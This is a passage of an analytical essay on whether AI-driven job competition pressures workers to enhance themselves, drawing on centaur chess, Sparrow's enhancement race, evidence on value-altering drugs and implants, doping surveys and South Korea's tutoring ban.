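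A 2024 analysis by the same researchers, mostly of older kinds of AI, found a similar pattern. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) highlights its finding that teams of a person and an AI beat the person by 0.46 standard deviations when the person was better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. In the newer data, AI also helped people most where it was stronger than they were. AI may therefore improve workers' performance most on the tasks that employers have least reason to give them.

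People also find it hard to supervise a machine that is usually right. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from roughly 80 percent to between 20 and 45 percent. In another experiment, recruiters with a better AI read résumés less carefully and made worse choices than recruiters whose AI was deliberately flawed. If lapses of attention are the problem, a drug that improves sustained attention might be more useful to people who check a machine's work than to people who compete with it. That is only a guess, because the recruiters may simply have trusted the AI too much, and a stimulant wouldn't fix that.

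Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI divided the work, which favors the second example over the first. They call this exploratory, because the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways. Experiments that test the AI alone may also be unusual, and short tasks can't show what happens to skills over years. Because peer review takes time, many of the published experiments used weaker models than those now on sale, which would tend to make people look more useful than they are today.

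### The lesson of chess

Chess players have faced machines that outperform them for longer than people in most professions have. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh, 2024) reports that in "freestyle" tournaments between 2005 and 2008, teams of people and computers, known as centaurs, beat both the best people and the best machines. Players said they could tell when to trust the program and when to trust themselves, even though it was stronger.

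To measure what then happened to ordinary chess skill, Krakowski and colleagues (2023) followed 112 players who had competed in three formats: conventional chess; centaur chess, where players can consult a program at any time; and engine chess, where the program plays and people only choose and tune it. The players' ratings averaged just over 1,800, and their programs' ratings averaged 3,155.

In conventional games, a player whose rating was higher by one standard deviation, or 183 points, was about 22 percentage points more likely to win. In centaur games this advantage all but vanished. Clearly bad moves became about six times rarer, and with fewer mistakes to exploit, more games were drawn:

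| Format | Games drawn |
|---|---|
| Conventional | 39% |
| Centaur | 54% |
| Engine | 77% |

A drug that made someone better at chess would therefore have helped in conventional tournaments but hardly at all in the other two. Krakowski and colleagues found lasting differences in how well players worked with programs, but these were unrelated or negatively related to ordinary chess skill. A worker who enhances the skill that used to matter might be improving the wrong one. Hale reports that some employees exaggerate how much AI has helped them, which suggests they already expect bosses to reward them for using machines well.

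The new skill may not last either. Shoresh paired a program that imitates human chess players with a much stronger one and found that, in principle, choosing well between their moves could produce a better player than either. But a network trained without chess expertise learned to make that choice better than an expert did. If a machine can also decide when to use the person's move, the person is no longer needed for that choice. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* similarly concludes that a much weaker human partner has few chances to improve a machine's individual moves and many chances to spoil them. It still leaves people a role in setting goals, choosing tools and handling exceptions.

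In correspondence chess, which allows players to use engines, the gaps between players were wide before engines became strong. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* notes that Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship by three points, and describes the game as an early warning for other disciplines. But chess is a rather special case because it has fixed rules, complete information and a clear winner, whereas an insurer may not know which of its decisions were mistakes.

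### Judgment, liability and a preference for people

There are three main reasons people might keep work that machines could do, and each has a different effect on how much they would gain from enhancing themselves.

A person may still have better judgment than the software on some cases, such as unusual insurance claims. Enhancement is most valuable in these cases. If the software can prepare any number of claims but only the analyst can decide the hard ones, the analyst's speed and accuracy limit what the whole insurer can do. The pressure on the analyst to enhance lasts until the software can decide the hard claims too.

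Liability is another reason to employ people. When an insurer rejects a claim, the customer may want a person to answer for the decision, and a court or regulator may require it. The insurer then needs an analyst who can sign the decision and take the blame, even if software would have decided equally well. A faster analyst could sign more decisions, but only up to a point, because someone who approves a claim every ten seconds isn't really taking responsibility for it. Careful employers would therefore have little reason to want the analyst enhanced, though careless ones might want it to get more decisions signed.

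Finally, customers may prefer people. Chess fans still watch human grandmasters, although programs play better. Where that preference decides who gets paid, people compete for rank with one another rather than with machines, as athletes do, and enhancement could be as tempting to them as it is to a sprinter. But customers who want a human doctor or singer may not want an enhanced one. At the Enhanced Games, the athletes who said they were undoped drew most of the attention. A preference for unenhanced people would weaken the pressure to enhance, provided that customers could tell who was enhanced.

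These replies show that roon's argument doesn't apply to some work, but not that an implant would make anyone better at that work. A judge's authority or a nurse's company doesn't depend on a fast link to a computer. The argument is strongest for jobs where the buyer cares only about the output and a machine can produce all of it. People would most want an implant to save those same jobs.

### Sparrow's enhanced rat race

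Enhanced workers could also face competition from people with newer enhancements. Sparrow asks what would happen if enhancements improved at about the pace of consumer electronics, so that a leading enhancement looked clumsy after five years and had perhaps stopped working after ten.

People could keep pace with improving machines if they could update their enhancements. Someone who takes a drug to sleep less can switch to a better one, and someone who wears an exoskeleton can take it off. Other enhancements are harder to replace. Removing an implant may damage the nerves that the next model needs. Some devices may work only if surgeons implant them in young children, whose brains can still learn to use them, as with cochlear implants for deaf children. A person can be enhanced as an embryo only once. Even when an update is possible, people who spent their savings on the first version may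 be unable to afford the second.

*Yesterday's child* (Sparrow, 2019) uses the example of gene editing. Children conceived in 2035 would have better enhancements than those conceived in 2030, and those conceived in 2040 would have better ones still. Workers' skills already go out of date, but workers can retrain, whereas an edited person would have no way to catch up. An outdated skill also usually affects only part of a worker's life, and people think of their skills as less central to who they are than their genes.

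People now spend perhaps 20 or 30 years near the peak of their powers relative to others. Sparrow thinks rapid progress could shorten that to two or three years in their early twenties, when they would have to work furiously to prepare for decades of falling behind. Longer lives would make this worse by adding more years of being outmatched. Some people might even end up worse off than if they had never been enhanced. For example, someone whose implant gave direct access to the internet might never learn to read, and the implant might then fail after its maker went out of business.

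The two-athlete doping game has no such decline, because Ada and Bea take the same drug and stay level. In Sparrow's race, people lose even if they were ahead of everyone their own age. They can also lose without wanting to beat anyone. Parents might choose a better memory for their child only because it is good to remember things, and the child would still have to compete with people who remember more.

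Sparrow therefore thinks it can be rational to adopt an enhancement while wishing that nobody could. Suppose, in arbitrary units, that someone who enhances gains 10 whatever others have, but loses 25 by falling behind later cohorts. Someone who stays unenhanced while others enhance loses 45. Enhancing is the better choice, because it leaves a person at −15 rather than −45. But if nobody could enhance, everyone would be at 0, so the same person could also sensibly vote for a ban.

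The argument works only if the enhancement leaves people worse off overall. If it were worth 40 on its own, everyone would end up at +15 despite falling behind, and a ban would hurt them. Sparrow accepts that some enhancements may be like this, and considers whether the wealth that enhanced people create could compensate those they overtake. The gains from earlier technology have often been spread very unevenly, which is a reason to doubt such compensation but doesn't rule it out. A government could also pay for everyone's enhancements, but it would have to update them all every few years.

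Sparrow's race is mainly a problem for implants and genetic enhancements. Little of it applies to the pills that the analyst's colleagues take, because if a better stimulant comes out next year, a 50-year-old can buy it as easily as a new graduate.

### Three replies to Sparrow

Schaefer doubts that genetic enhancements would improve so quickly. *Towards Realism about Genetic Enhancement* (2019) argues that a large gain in intelligence would require editing a great many genes at once, with side effects on other traits. Researchers would have to wait until the children grew up to learn whether an edit had worked, so no one could know within five or ten years that a newer version was better. Trade-offs would also make versions hard to rank. For example, the edit that He Jiankui made to protect children from HIV may leave them more vulnerable to West Nile virus.

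Sparrow also doubts that progress will be fast, and assumes it only because enthusiasts for enhancement rely on that assumption. Schaefer's objection is therefore more a reason to think the race won't happen soon than a refutation. Current estimates for embryo selection support that expectation. If one cohort averaged 4 IQ points more than the cohort ten years older, a randomly chosen younger worker would outscore a randomly chosen older one only about 57 percent of the time, which most people would hardly notice. But nearly 2 percent of the younger cohort would pass a cutoff that only 1 percent of the older cohort could meet, so slow progress could still cause trouble in the most selective jobs.

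In *Embracing Human Obsolescence*, Danaher says that Sparrow has picked the wrong threat, because AI and robots are likely to make human abilities obsolete much sooner than gene editing will. He thinks enhancement is unlikely to keep people competitive with machines, since enhancement technologies are still basic and aren't improving quickly. The timing supports his view, as children selected as embryos today won't be looking for work until the late 2040s, and nobody can say what a given level of machine performance will cost by then.

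Danaher's main point is that falling behind is a catastrophe only for people who think a life is worth what it produces. If machines take over production, people could put more weight on friendship, satisfaction and play, and could even choose enhancements that make them more playful instead of more productive. This is an attractive answer to the shame and envy that Sparrow describes, but it is less help to an analyst, who may be sure that a person's worth doesn't depend on output and still need a salary to pay the rent. Danaher's future requires another source of income as well as a change of attitude.

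Savulescu, in *Rational Freedom and Six Mistakes of a Bioconservative*, objects to holding people back so that nobody falls behind. Suppose parents could edit an embryo so that their child lived to 160, but the law forbade it because children born later might live to 320. The child would lose 80 good years to spare someone from feeling outdated. Savulescu calls this leveling down, and notes that people who lived to 80 when most died at 50 would have caused the same problem.

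The objection is convincing for long life, because one person's extra years don't shorten anyone else's. It is weaker for abilities that people use to compete for scarce jobs. A child with an excellent memory may grow up to lose a place at a law firm to someone with a better one, and that loss causes more than envy. In the arithmetic above, Savulescu describes an enhancement worth 40 and Sparrow describes one worth 10. They disagree more about how many enhancements are of each kind than about the logic.

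Savulescu also accuses Sparrow of treating social consequences as inevitable, arguing that laws could distribute enhancements fairly and people could learn to treat one another as equals. One suggestion is to forbid freezing embryos for long periods. A person whose embryo could have been frozen for ten years, until editing improved, might complain of having missed out. Under the ban, waiting would have meant using a different egg and sperm, so someone else would have been born instead and the complaint would not apply. But people born earlier would still have to compete for jobs with people born later with better enhancements.

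### When the pressure would be strong, brief or absent

If nobody or everybody takes the pill, each of the sixty analysts competing for ten places has a 1 in 6 chance of keeping the job. Someone who takes it alone has a 1 in 4 chance, and someone who abstains when the rest take it has a 1 in 12 chance. In both cases, taking the pill raises the analyst's chance by about 8 percentage points. If keeping the job pays $50,000 a year more than the next best option, that increase is worth about $4,200 a year, and taking the pill is the dominant strategy if its price and risks come to less than that.

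The pill's value depends mostly on how long the jobs will last. If it will be three years before the software can decide hard claims, the pill is worth $12,500 to each analyst, and the pressure to take it would be strong. If it will be three months, the pill is worth about $1,000, enough that people might still try a cheap stimulant. An implant that needs surgery and months of practice would make no sense for a job that short, and few parents would choose an embryo's genes for the sake of any particular job.

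The analysts may not know which case they are in. One who expects three years and gets three months will have taken risks that were not worth taking, and an employer has little reason to correct the mistake while it makes people work harder. Fear of AI could therefore produce more pressure than AI's progress justifies, just as overestimating a drug's effects encourages athletes to take it.

Workers would feel almost no pressure to enhance themselves where a machine does the whole job better than an enhanced person could, since none of the sixty would keep their jobs. They would also feel little pressure where an employer mainly wants someone to be accountable or to keep people company, or where skilled workers are so scarce that nobody fears coming last. The analyst who left insurance for such a job could stop taking the pill, unless already dependent on it. Workers who moved from one shrinking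 occupation to the next might face the same three-month contest repeatedly.

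## How enhancement could change what people value

An analyst who keeps taking a stimulant to stay employed may end up wanting different things. Suppose the analyst has always left at five to eat dinner with the children. On the drug, evening work starts to seem more interesting than dinner, and after a year the analyst no longer minds missing the meal. The analyst still has the job and feels fine. Whether something has gone wrong depends on what caused the change and whether the analyst would have accepted it beforehand.

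### What counts as value erosion

Value erosion occurs when competition gradually leads people to lose aims they would have wished to keep. In *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2020) arrives at the idea by generalizing the common worry that AI developers will cut corners on safety to get ahead of one another. People in a fierce contest will also be tempted to give up other things they care about if doing so improves their chances. Dafoe's examples from today's global economy are privacy, relative equality and markets without monopolies.

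In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe said that "technology doesn't force us, it merely opens the door", and that military and economic competition pushes people through it. Once one group gains an advantage from a technology, others have to adopt it or risk losing their resources to that group.

Many changes of mind have nothing to do with competition. Someone may work less after a friend's illness, or give up a prejudice after meeting the people it was about. To judge a change, it helps to ask whether the person would have accepted it in advance, knowing its cause. The analyst might accept coming to love the work through understanding it better, but few people would accept losing interest in their children because three colleagues had started taking a pill.

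The check isn't perfect, because people can be wrong about what they ought to value. Someone with a prejudice, for example, might object to losing it. In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom describes transhumanists as hoping that people will develop new values that make lives better than present human values can. If they are right, some changes people would now resist could be improvements. But competition favors changes that help people win, and it would be a coincidence if all of those changes also made lives better.

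Competition could erode human values in three ways. An enhancement could directly alter what its user wants. A long series of changes, each acceptable to the person making it, could add up to one that the person would have refused at the start. People who give up aims that put them at a competitive disadvantage could also prosper and become more common, even if nobody's values change.

### Drugs that create new desires

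The best evidence that a drug can change what people pursue comes from the treatment of Parkinson's disease. The disease destroys brain cells that make dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in movement and reward. Some patients who take dopamine agonists, drugs that stimulate the brain's dopamine receptors directly, begin to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively.

Wolfschlag, Ståhl and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical aspects of impulsive-compulsive behaviors under dopaminergic treatment*, reviewed 349 studies, most of them in Parkinson's patients. Estimates of how many patients have these behaviors range from about 6 percent in some East Asian groups to more than 50 percent elsewhere, but most fall between 15 and 35 percent. The median estimates are 7.9 percent for hypersexuality, 7.2 percent for compulsive shopping and 3.9 percent for pathological gambling.

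In Luxembourg, Binck, Pauly and colleagues (2020) found signs of an impulse control disorder in 15.4 percent of patients who took agonists and 6.9 percent of those who did not (*Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder*). In Spain, *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson's disease with impulse control disorders* reports such disorders in 12.7 percent of Parkinson's patients and 1.6 percent of a control group.

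*Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease* (Corvol et al., 2018) followed patients over time and found that about 46 percent developed a disorder within five years. The figure is high partly because it includes people who had recovered by the end. The disorders were about four times as common among patients who had ever used a dopamine agonist, although the confidence interval was wide, from 1.8 to 10.1 times.

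In studies like these, doctors chose who received which drug, so the patients on agonists may already have differed from the rest. But other evidence makes the drugs a likely cause. Corvol and colleagues found that the risk rose with dose and length of treatment, and that the disorders gradually went away after patients stopped. Wolfschlag and colleagues also found reports of the same behavior in people who took these drugs for restless legs or pituitary disorders, where Parkinson's disease can't explain it.

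It is less clear that the drugs change anyone's values. A patient who gambles away the family's savings and is ashamed of it may care about the savings as much as ever. The drug has then created a powerful desire without changing what the patient thinks is important. Other patients may see nothing wrong with what they do. In one Swiss study that Wolfschlag and colleagues describe, relatives reported hypersexuality in 55 percent of patients, but only 17 percent of patients reported it themselves. Some patients may have been embarrassed. Others may no longer have thought of their behavior as a problem, and the drug would have changed a value only in those patients.

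Methylphenidate and amphetamine also increase dopamine activity, but by raising the amount of dopamine between cells. Wolfschlag and colleagues doubt that findings from Parkinson's patients apply even to people who take dopamine drugs for other illnesses, so those findings are weak evidence about a healthy analyst who takes methylphenidate. They still show that a drug can change a person's motivation in ways neither doctor nor patient intended.

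Competition could make such a side effect worse. A patient whose family complains about the gambling can ask for a lower dose, but a worker who needs a drug to keep a job would have a strong reason to ignore the family or not tell the doctor.

### Electrodes and steroids

Deep brain stimulation sends electrical pulses through electrodes implanted in the brain to treat conditions such as Parkinson's. Pugh (2020) notes in *Clarifying the Normative Significance of ‘Personality Changes’ Following Deep Brain Stimulation* that some patients became hypersexual afterward and others reported more apathy.

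Researchers disagree about how common these changes are. In a review, Gilbert and colleagues found that only 12.5 percent of first-hand studies gave significant evidence linking stimulation to changes in personality or the sense of self. They also criticized the eight primary studies of the question for lacking control groups. Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, defend ethicists' interest in the subject but agree that the changes seem relatively rare. The literature has far more argument than data. Of the 77 works in a 2025 review, *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders*, 65 were opinion pieces or literature reviews, and only two reported original quantitative data.

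Even when a patient does change, the electrodes may not be the direct cause. Someone whose tremor disappears after ten years may become restless or quarrel with a spouse because life has suddenly changed. Doctors can sometimes test this by switching the device off. If a patient's personality changed while the tremor stayed the same, and the old personality then returned, the current was probably the cause. But when the tremor improves and the personality changes together, switching the device off usually reverses both, so the test can't show whether the current changed the personality directly or did so by relieving the tremor.

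Pugh and colleagues think this question matters little to patients, who have to live with the change either way. It matters more for enhancement, because a healthy person has no illness to recover from. If a patient's change came from recovery, it is no evidence of what an implant would do to a healthy analyst.

Steroids have a reputation for making men violent, but surveys of users can't show whether they do, because aggressive men may be more likely to take them. Harrison Pope and colleagues avoided this problem in a randomized trial, published in 2000, that gave men both testosterone and a placebo at different times. The men behaved somewhat more aggressively in a laboratory game while on testosterone. But of the 50 who reached the highest dose, 600 milligrams a week, 42 showed minimal psychiatric effects and only two became markedly hypomanic, meaning unusually energetic, elated or irritable.

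Judging by the trial, a strong reaction is possible but uncommon at that dose. The risk may be higher for the many bodybuilders who take larger doses and combine several steroids. A short temper is also different from new priorities, although someone who acts on a short temper for years could lose friendships they wanted to keep.

### Twenty small steps

A commitment could also fade through a series of changes that each seem minor. Suppose an enhancement leaves the analyst with 95 percent of an earlier commitment to family life, and the analyst accepts this to keep the job. A year later a better version comes out, and the analyst, who now cares slightly less about family, accepts another 5 percent loss. After 20 such steps, about 36 percent of the original commitment remains (0.95^20). The analyst agreed to each step but would have refused all 20 together at the start.

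The result depends heavily on what happens at each step:

| Assumption | Commitment left after 20 steps |
|---|---|
| Each step keeps 95% | 36% |
| Each step keeps 99% | 82% |
| Half of the steps weaken it by 5% and half strengthen it by 5% | 98% |
| Each step keeps 95%, but the analyst refuses to go below 80% of the original | 81% |

The 36 percent figure therefore holds only if every change goes in the same direction, nothing restores the commitment between steps, and the analyst compares each step only with the one before. Competition makes the first condition more plausible, because if family dinners always reduce output, people who insist on having them are at a disadvantage in each round of layoffs. The other two conditions are less certain. For example, a holiday with the children might restore much of the commitment the analyst had lost.

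Giving a commitment a percentage is also artificial, because some people would let five dinners a week become three and then refuse to give up another. Nobody has measured people's values through a long series of enhancements, so the calculation shows how erosion could happen but is not evidence that it does.

In the last row, the analyst stops after four steps by remembering the original standard. This should be easier with pills than with some implants. Pugh and colleagues point out that a drug wears off, so people often decide whether to take the next dose when they feel little or no effect from the last one. Brain stimulation usually runs continuously, so patients decide whether to continue while it is affecting them. An enhancement implant that was always on would create the same difficulty, and switching it off regularly could help. That would not help someone whose parents chose their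 genes, because that person never had earlier values to compare.

The analyst's approval at each step is weak evidence that the changes are good, since every version of the analyst approves. The first version's disapproval isn't decisive either, because what people value can reasonably change with their circumstances. Someone may care less about family dinners after 20 years because the children have left home.

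### When people with fewer commitments win

The values of a group can change even if no member's values do. Suppose that 20 of the insurer's 60 analysts would give up their evenings for work and 40 would not. The insurer needs only ten analysts and keeps those with the highest output, eight from the first group and two from the second. The share of analysts who would give up their evenings has risen from a third to four fifths, though every analyst cares about the same things as before. Leadbetter worries that weak sanctions could change a sport in the same way, by leaving it to the athletes who mind doping least.

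Enhancement could speed up changes in what people value. A drug that replaced sleep would give the largest advantage to people who wanted to spend the extra hours working. Those who used the time to see friends would gain less at work, although they might enjoy it more.

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, takes this process to an extreme by imagining "uploads", human minds that run on computers and can copy themselves. In one scenario, uploads save effort by outsourcing arithmetic, conversation and eventually decisions to specialized modules. Those who prefer to do these things themselves are less efficient and are outcompeted. The economy keeps growing, but it may eventually contain no conscious being to enjoy the wealth. In a second scenario, the workers stay conscious but do only dull work, because humor, love and play no longer help anyone compete.

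Bostrom argues that there is no strong reason to assume evolution will keep producing things people value, without predicting whether it will. Music and jokes may have spread partly because they are hard-to-fake signs of ability. But an advanced mind might not need such displays, because it could let an auditor inspect its abilities directly, much as a bank checks a borrower's financial records and ignores an expensive watch.

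A small advantage can change a whole population. Suppose people who have given up an aim that uses up resources hold 1 percent of all resources, and their resources grow 5 percent faster per period than everyone else's. At the start, everyone else has 99 times as much. The two groups hold equal amounts when 1.05ⁿ = 99, which gives *n* = ln 99 ÷ ln 1.05, or about 94 periods. After another 94, the group that gave up the aim holds 99 percent. If its advantage were only 1 percent, it would need about 462 periods to reach half.

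How soon this would matter depends on the length of a period. Ninety-four periods would last about a long human lifetime if each is a year, or more than 2,300 years if each is a 25-year generation. Bostrom's uploads could double their numbers in days, so a similar process might take them very little time.

People's share of resources can also shrink without making them poorer. If the original majority's resources grow by 2 percent a period, they are more than six times as large after 94 periods, even though the majority's share has fallen from 99 to about 50 percent. Bostrom distinguishes this from extinction but would still consider it a disaster if the trend continued, because most resources would go to beings who did nothing worthwhile with them. He also doubts that a shrinking group could protect its property forever.

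Several things could stop the process. Children do not always share their parents' priorities. If about 4.8 percent of the faster group's resources passed in each period to heirs or converts who held the old aims, the group would never grow beyond its original 1 percent. Taxing the group at the same rate and giving the money to everyone else would have the same effect. Bostrom suggests subsidizing worthwhile activities and taxing those that crowd them out. He expects a country that did this alone to fall behind its rivals, so he favors global coordination.

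The advantage might also disappear, because someone who never rests or sees friends may make worse decisions, and customers might avoid a firm that employed only such people. Bostrom's argument is therefore strongest for aims that continually take time or money and that nobody else will pay to support.

People might also give up an aim before they have to. Bostrom notes that groups that expect to lose may drop their less productive activities early. Similarly, the analyst might stop going home for dinner because of a rumor about layoffs.

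### Can good values compete?

People with aims that don't help them compete could still prosper if they could copy their rivals' methods. Carlsmith's July 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?* examines this possibility, which the AI researcher Paul Christiano called the strategy-stealing assumption. Suppose one person wants money to build hospitals and another wants it to buy yachts. Both can run the same kind of company and invest the profits in the same way. They differ only in what they eventually buy, so neither aim has to be a handicap.

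The assumption can fail if good values rule out some winning methods. A person who refuses to lie may lose to one who is willing to, and a person who stops to ask whether a plan is wrong may lose to one who doesn't.

Carlsmith's main example is a "locust", an imaginary being that wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. A locust would burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1 percent faster, but anyone who wanted to use the galaxy for something would refuse.

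Carlsmith distinguishes this from ordinary arms races, which every side has a reason to end by agreement. A locust, which wants only to grow, has no such reason. The same difference could arise at the insurance company. A colleague who takes a stimulant only to keep a job would welcome a pact to abstain, but one who had come to care only about output would see the pact as a loss. Value erosion could therefore make the race impossible to stop by agreement.

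Carlsmith also gives some reasons for optimism. Locusts would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships, and intelligence may bring consciousness or cooperation. One commenter on the talk put the chance that defenders have the advantage in space at about 80 percent, though such guesses are almost impossible to test. On that estimate, leaving locusts unrestrained would reduce the future's expected value by roughly a fifth.

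The talk argues that if AI systems did most of the work on people's behalf, people could keep aims that would lose them a job today. Similarly, parents who love their children can pay a guard to protect them, and the guard doesn't need to love the children. This is an argument against merging with machines to stay competitive, since a worker who uses a separate machine can improve it without changing their own motivation. But most people live on wages and don't own enough machines to replace that income.

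### What athletes say they would give up

If intense competition erodes values, elite athletes are an obvious group to study. For decades, writers on doping have repeated that half of them would die for a medal. *Dying to Win?* (Moston, Hutchinson and Engelberg, 2017) traced the claim to a 1978 book by Mirkin and Hoffman. The book reported that more than half of the top runners they asked said they would take a pill that would make them Olympic champions but kill them within a year.

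The physician Bob Goldman adapted the question for a 1984 book. He asked 198 athletes, mostly weightlifters, throwers and jumpers, whether they would take a magic drug that would let them win every competition for five years and then kill them. According to Goldman, 103 of them, or 52 percent, said yes. The question became known as Goldman's dilemma.

The book did not explain how Goldman chose the athletes, and Goldman knew which answer would suit the book. Later writers made the survey sound more rigorous. A 1997 Sports Illustrated article said Goldman had repeated it every two years since 1982, but Moston and colleagues could not confirm this from Goldman's books. Some scientific papers then misreported the interval as twice a year. The head of Britain's anti-doping agency cited the dilemma to a parliamentary inquiry in 2016. Moston and colleagues argue that the story helps justify strict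 rules by suggesting that athletes need protection from themselves.

Connor, Woolf and Mazanov, in *Would they dope?* (2013), put the dilemma to 212 athletes at a track and field meet in Canada. They varied the order of the wording and interviewed some athletes in person while others answered anonymously on a laptop, but neither made a significant difference. What mattered was whether the drug was fatal and whether it was legal:

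| Drug that guarantees an Olympic gold medal | Athletes who would take it |
|---|---|
| Illegal, undetectable and fatal in five years | 2 (0.9%) |
| Legal and fatal in five years | 13 (6.1%) |
| Illegal and undetectable, with no mention of death | 25 (11.8%) |

In an earlier survey of 250 ordinary Australians, two accepted the original bargain, almost the same rate as among the athletes. These answers give no sign that years of competition had made winning more important to athletes than their lives.

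Legality seems to have mattered to the athletes even though nobody could have caught them. More of them accepted a fatal drug when it was legal than when it was illegal, and none of the 13 who would take the legal, fatal drug would take an illegal one that did no harm. This suggests that those 13 were more willing to die for a medal than to cheat for one, though they are a small group and some may have been joking.

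The athletes were 21 years old on average, and only a fifth had competed internationally, so the most committed competitors may answer differently. Athletes may also hide their willingness to dope. Only 12 percent of these athletes said they would take an illegal drug that guaranteed a gold medal, while Ulrich and colleagues concluded that at least 30 percent of athletes at the 2011 World Championships had doped. Those were different athletes, but the gap is a reason to treat the 12 percent with caution. The fall from 52 to about 1 percent also doesn't show that attitudes changed, because Goldman asked different athletes a different question.

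In follow-up interviews described by Adelphi University, athletes gave another reason for refusing the bargain. They found it hard to believe that a pill could replace training and skill, and thought that taking one would undermine years of hard work. They valued the slow process of becoming an elite athlete as well as the medal. An analyst who enjoys getting better at the job might turn down a pill for the same reason, if refusing would not seriously harm their career.

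### Could enhancement strengthen values?

Some philosophers think biomedical enhancement could make people morally better. In a 2008 paper, Thomas Douglas argued that it could be permissible for people to weaken emotions that interfere with good motives, such as a violent temper or an aversion to people of another race. If someone already wishes they didn't have these feelings, losing them would help that person live by their values rather than erode those values.

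Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu made a more urgent argument in the same year. They feared that smarter people with more powerful technology could do enormous harm if their concern for others didn't improve too. They thought moral education alone might be too slow, and they argued that if researchers ever developed safe moral enhancements, these should be obligatory, like schooling.

The philosopher John Harris objected that a drug that prevented people from acting badly would take away their freedom to choose well. His objection is convincing for a drug that makes bad acts impossible, but less so for one that calms a person enough to think. A more immediate problem is that no available drug reliably makes healthy people fairer or kinder.

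Competition could also discourage moral enhancement. Suppose a pill made Ada feel guilty enough to lower her payoff by 30 whenever she doped. In the original doping game, with a prize of 100 and an expected sanction of 30, she would then stay clean whatever Bea did. But if Ada alone took the pill, she would lose to a doped Bea. Deciding whether to take it is therefore a prisoner's dilemma too, because both skiers would be better off if both took it, but each does better by refusing. That supports Persson and Savulescu's view that people would not take enough moral enhancements voluntarily, though it doesn't settle who should have the power to require them.

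A more selective conscience would be easier to spread. If the pill made athletes feel guilty only about doping against a clean rival, as in the stag hunt, Ada would lose nothing by taking it alone, because she would still dope against a doped Bea.

Ordinary enhancements could also help people live by the values they already have. Methylphenidate slightly improved people's ability to resist automatic responses in tests. If the analyst used it to finish work by five, the family could still eat dinner together. But under competitive pressure, the insurer might respond by giving the analyst more claims.

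### Has any enhancement eroded values?

No current enhancement has been shown to erode healthy people's values broadly. Pugh and colleagues think the evidence on brain stimulation suggests that even an electrode in a diseased brain rarely changes a patient's personality. The Parkinson's drugs often cause particular compulsions, but patients with a gambling problem don't generally stop loving their families or caring about fairness. The students who said stimulants made them more motivated were describing a temporary effect.

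This is good evidence that an occasional pill is unlikely to transform someone, but weaker evidence about years of daily use, because most studies of cognitive enhancers last hours and measure memory or attention. Few researchers have asked whether long-term users see less of their friends and, if so, whether it bothers them.

Another objection is that competition doesn't always erode values, since fierce economic and military competition over the past two centuries has gone along with more freedom and better living conditions. Dafoe (2022) replies that life did not obviously improve after the invention of farming, and that industrial economies may have treated people better because they needed educated, free workers and the support of citizens. If AI greatly reduced the need for human labor, this reason to treat people well would weaken. The reply is plausible, but it depends on AI replacing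 more labor than it makes valuable, and on governments needing their citizens' support less than they do now.

Dafoe adds that slow erosion may be easier to notice and manage than a sudden catastrophe, but may also attract too little attention until it is hard to reverse. Researchers could look for it by asking new users of an enhancement to write down what they would refuse to give up, then asking again every few years. They should also ask the users' families, since relatives in the Swiss study reported far more hypersexuality than the patients did.

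## What it takes to restrain an enhancement race

The insurance analyst might happily give up the stimulant if the other 59 analysts did too, but has no way to make them. Sports federations try to solve this problem for athletes, with mixed success. The doping models and the record of enforcement suggest that a rule against enhancement works best under five conditions:

1. Someone can detect the enhancement.
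2. One body controls entry to the contest.
3. Exclusion hurts.
4. Most competitors want the rule.
5. Outsiders who ignore the rule can't take the prize.

Control over entry matters because it determines how much a competitor loses by being excluded. In Haugen's game, a 20 percent chance of catching a doper is enough to keep both skiers clean if the prize is 100 and a skier who is caught loses 300. If a banned skier could join a rival league and recover four fifths of that loss, she would lose only 60, and testers would have to catch her more than 83 percent of the time to deter her.

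Support from competitors matters because tests miss so many dopers. Armstrong's former teammates and the head of Moscow's laboratory revealed doping that years of testing had missed, and people are more likely to report violations of a rule they believe in. Outsiders matter because a rule that binds only some competitors lets the others enhance themselves and win, as when Ada faces a heavy penalty and Bea a light one.

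The conditions hold to very different degrees in sport, work and international politics:

| | Elite sport | Licensed profession | Open labor market | Rival states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use can be detected | Partly | Partly | Rarely | Rarely |
| One body controls entry | Mostly | Within one country | No | No |
| Exclusion hurts | Yes | Yes | A little | Hard to impose |
| Most competitors want the rule | Probably | Unknown | Unknown | Unlikely |
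| Outsiders can't take the prize | Mostly | Partly | No | No |

These ratings are rough judgments. A medical board could test surgeons for drugs much as a federation tests cyclists, and it could end a surgeon's career by revoking their license. But a urine test can't distinguish a surgeon who takes amphetamine for ADHD from one who takes it to perform better, so the board would need medical exemptions, and some surgeons would abuse them. Patients may also prefer a surgeon who takes a drug to stay alert over one who takes nothing.

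In an open labor market, an analyst fired for taking stimulants can apply to another insurer, which may not care. A pact among analysts also doesn't bind software, but this is less of an obstacle than it seems. Even if pay fell as fast as the average cost of AI, analysts who gave up a pill that raised output by 20 percent would be replaced less than a month sooner.

### South Korea's ban on private tutoring

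Private tutoring is partly like doping. South Korea's most prestigious universities have limited places, so if every applicant takes extra lessons, no more of them get in. Unlike most doping, though, lessons can also teach something worth knowing.

In 1980 South Korea's military ruler, Chun Doo-hwan, banned private lessons. According to DW's *S. Korea struggles to clamp down on cram schools*, he wanted to make access to education fairer and relieve parents of the cost, and most of the public welcomed the ban. So many of the people competing supported the ban at first.

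*Locked in*, a study based on interviews with 28 experts on Korean education, describes what followed Korea's ban on private tutoring. Tutors who broke the law charged extra for the risk. Some researchers think families spent less on lessons, but spending may have risen, and there are no reliable figures from the 1980s. The ban did not reduce competition for the top universities.

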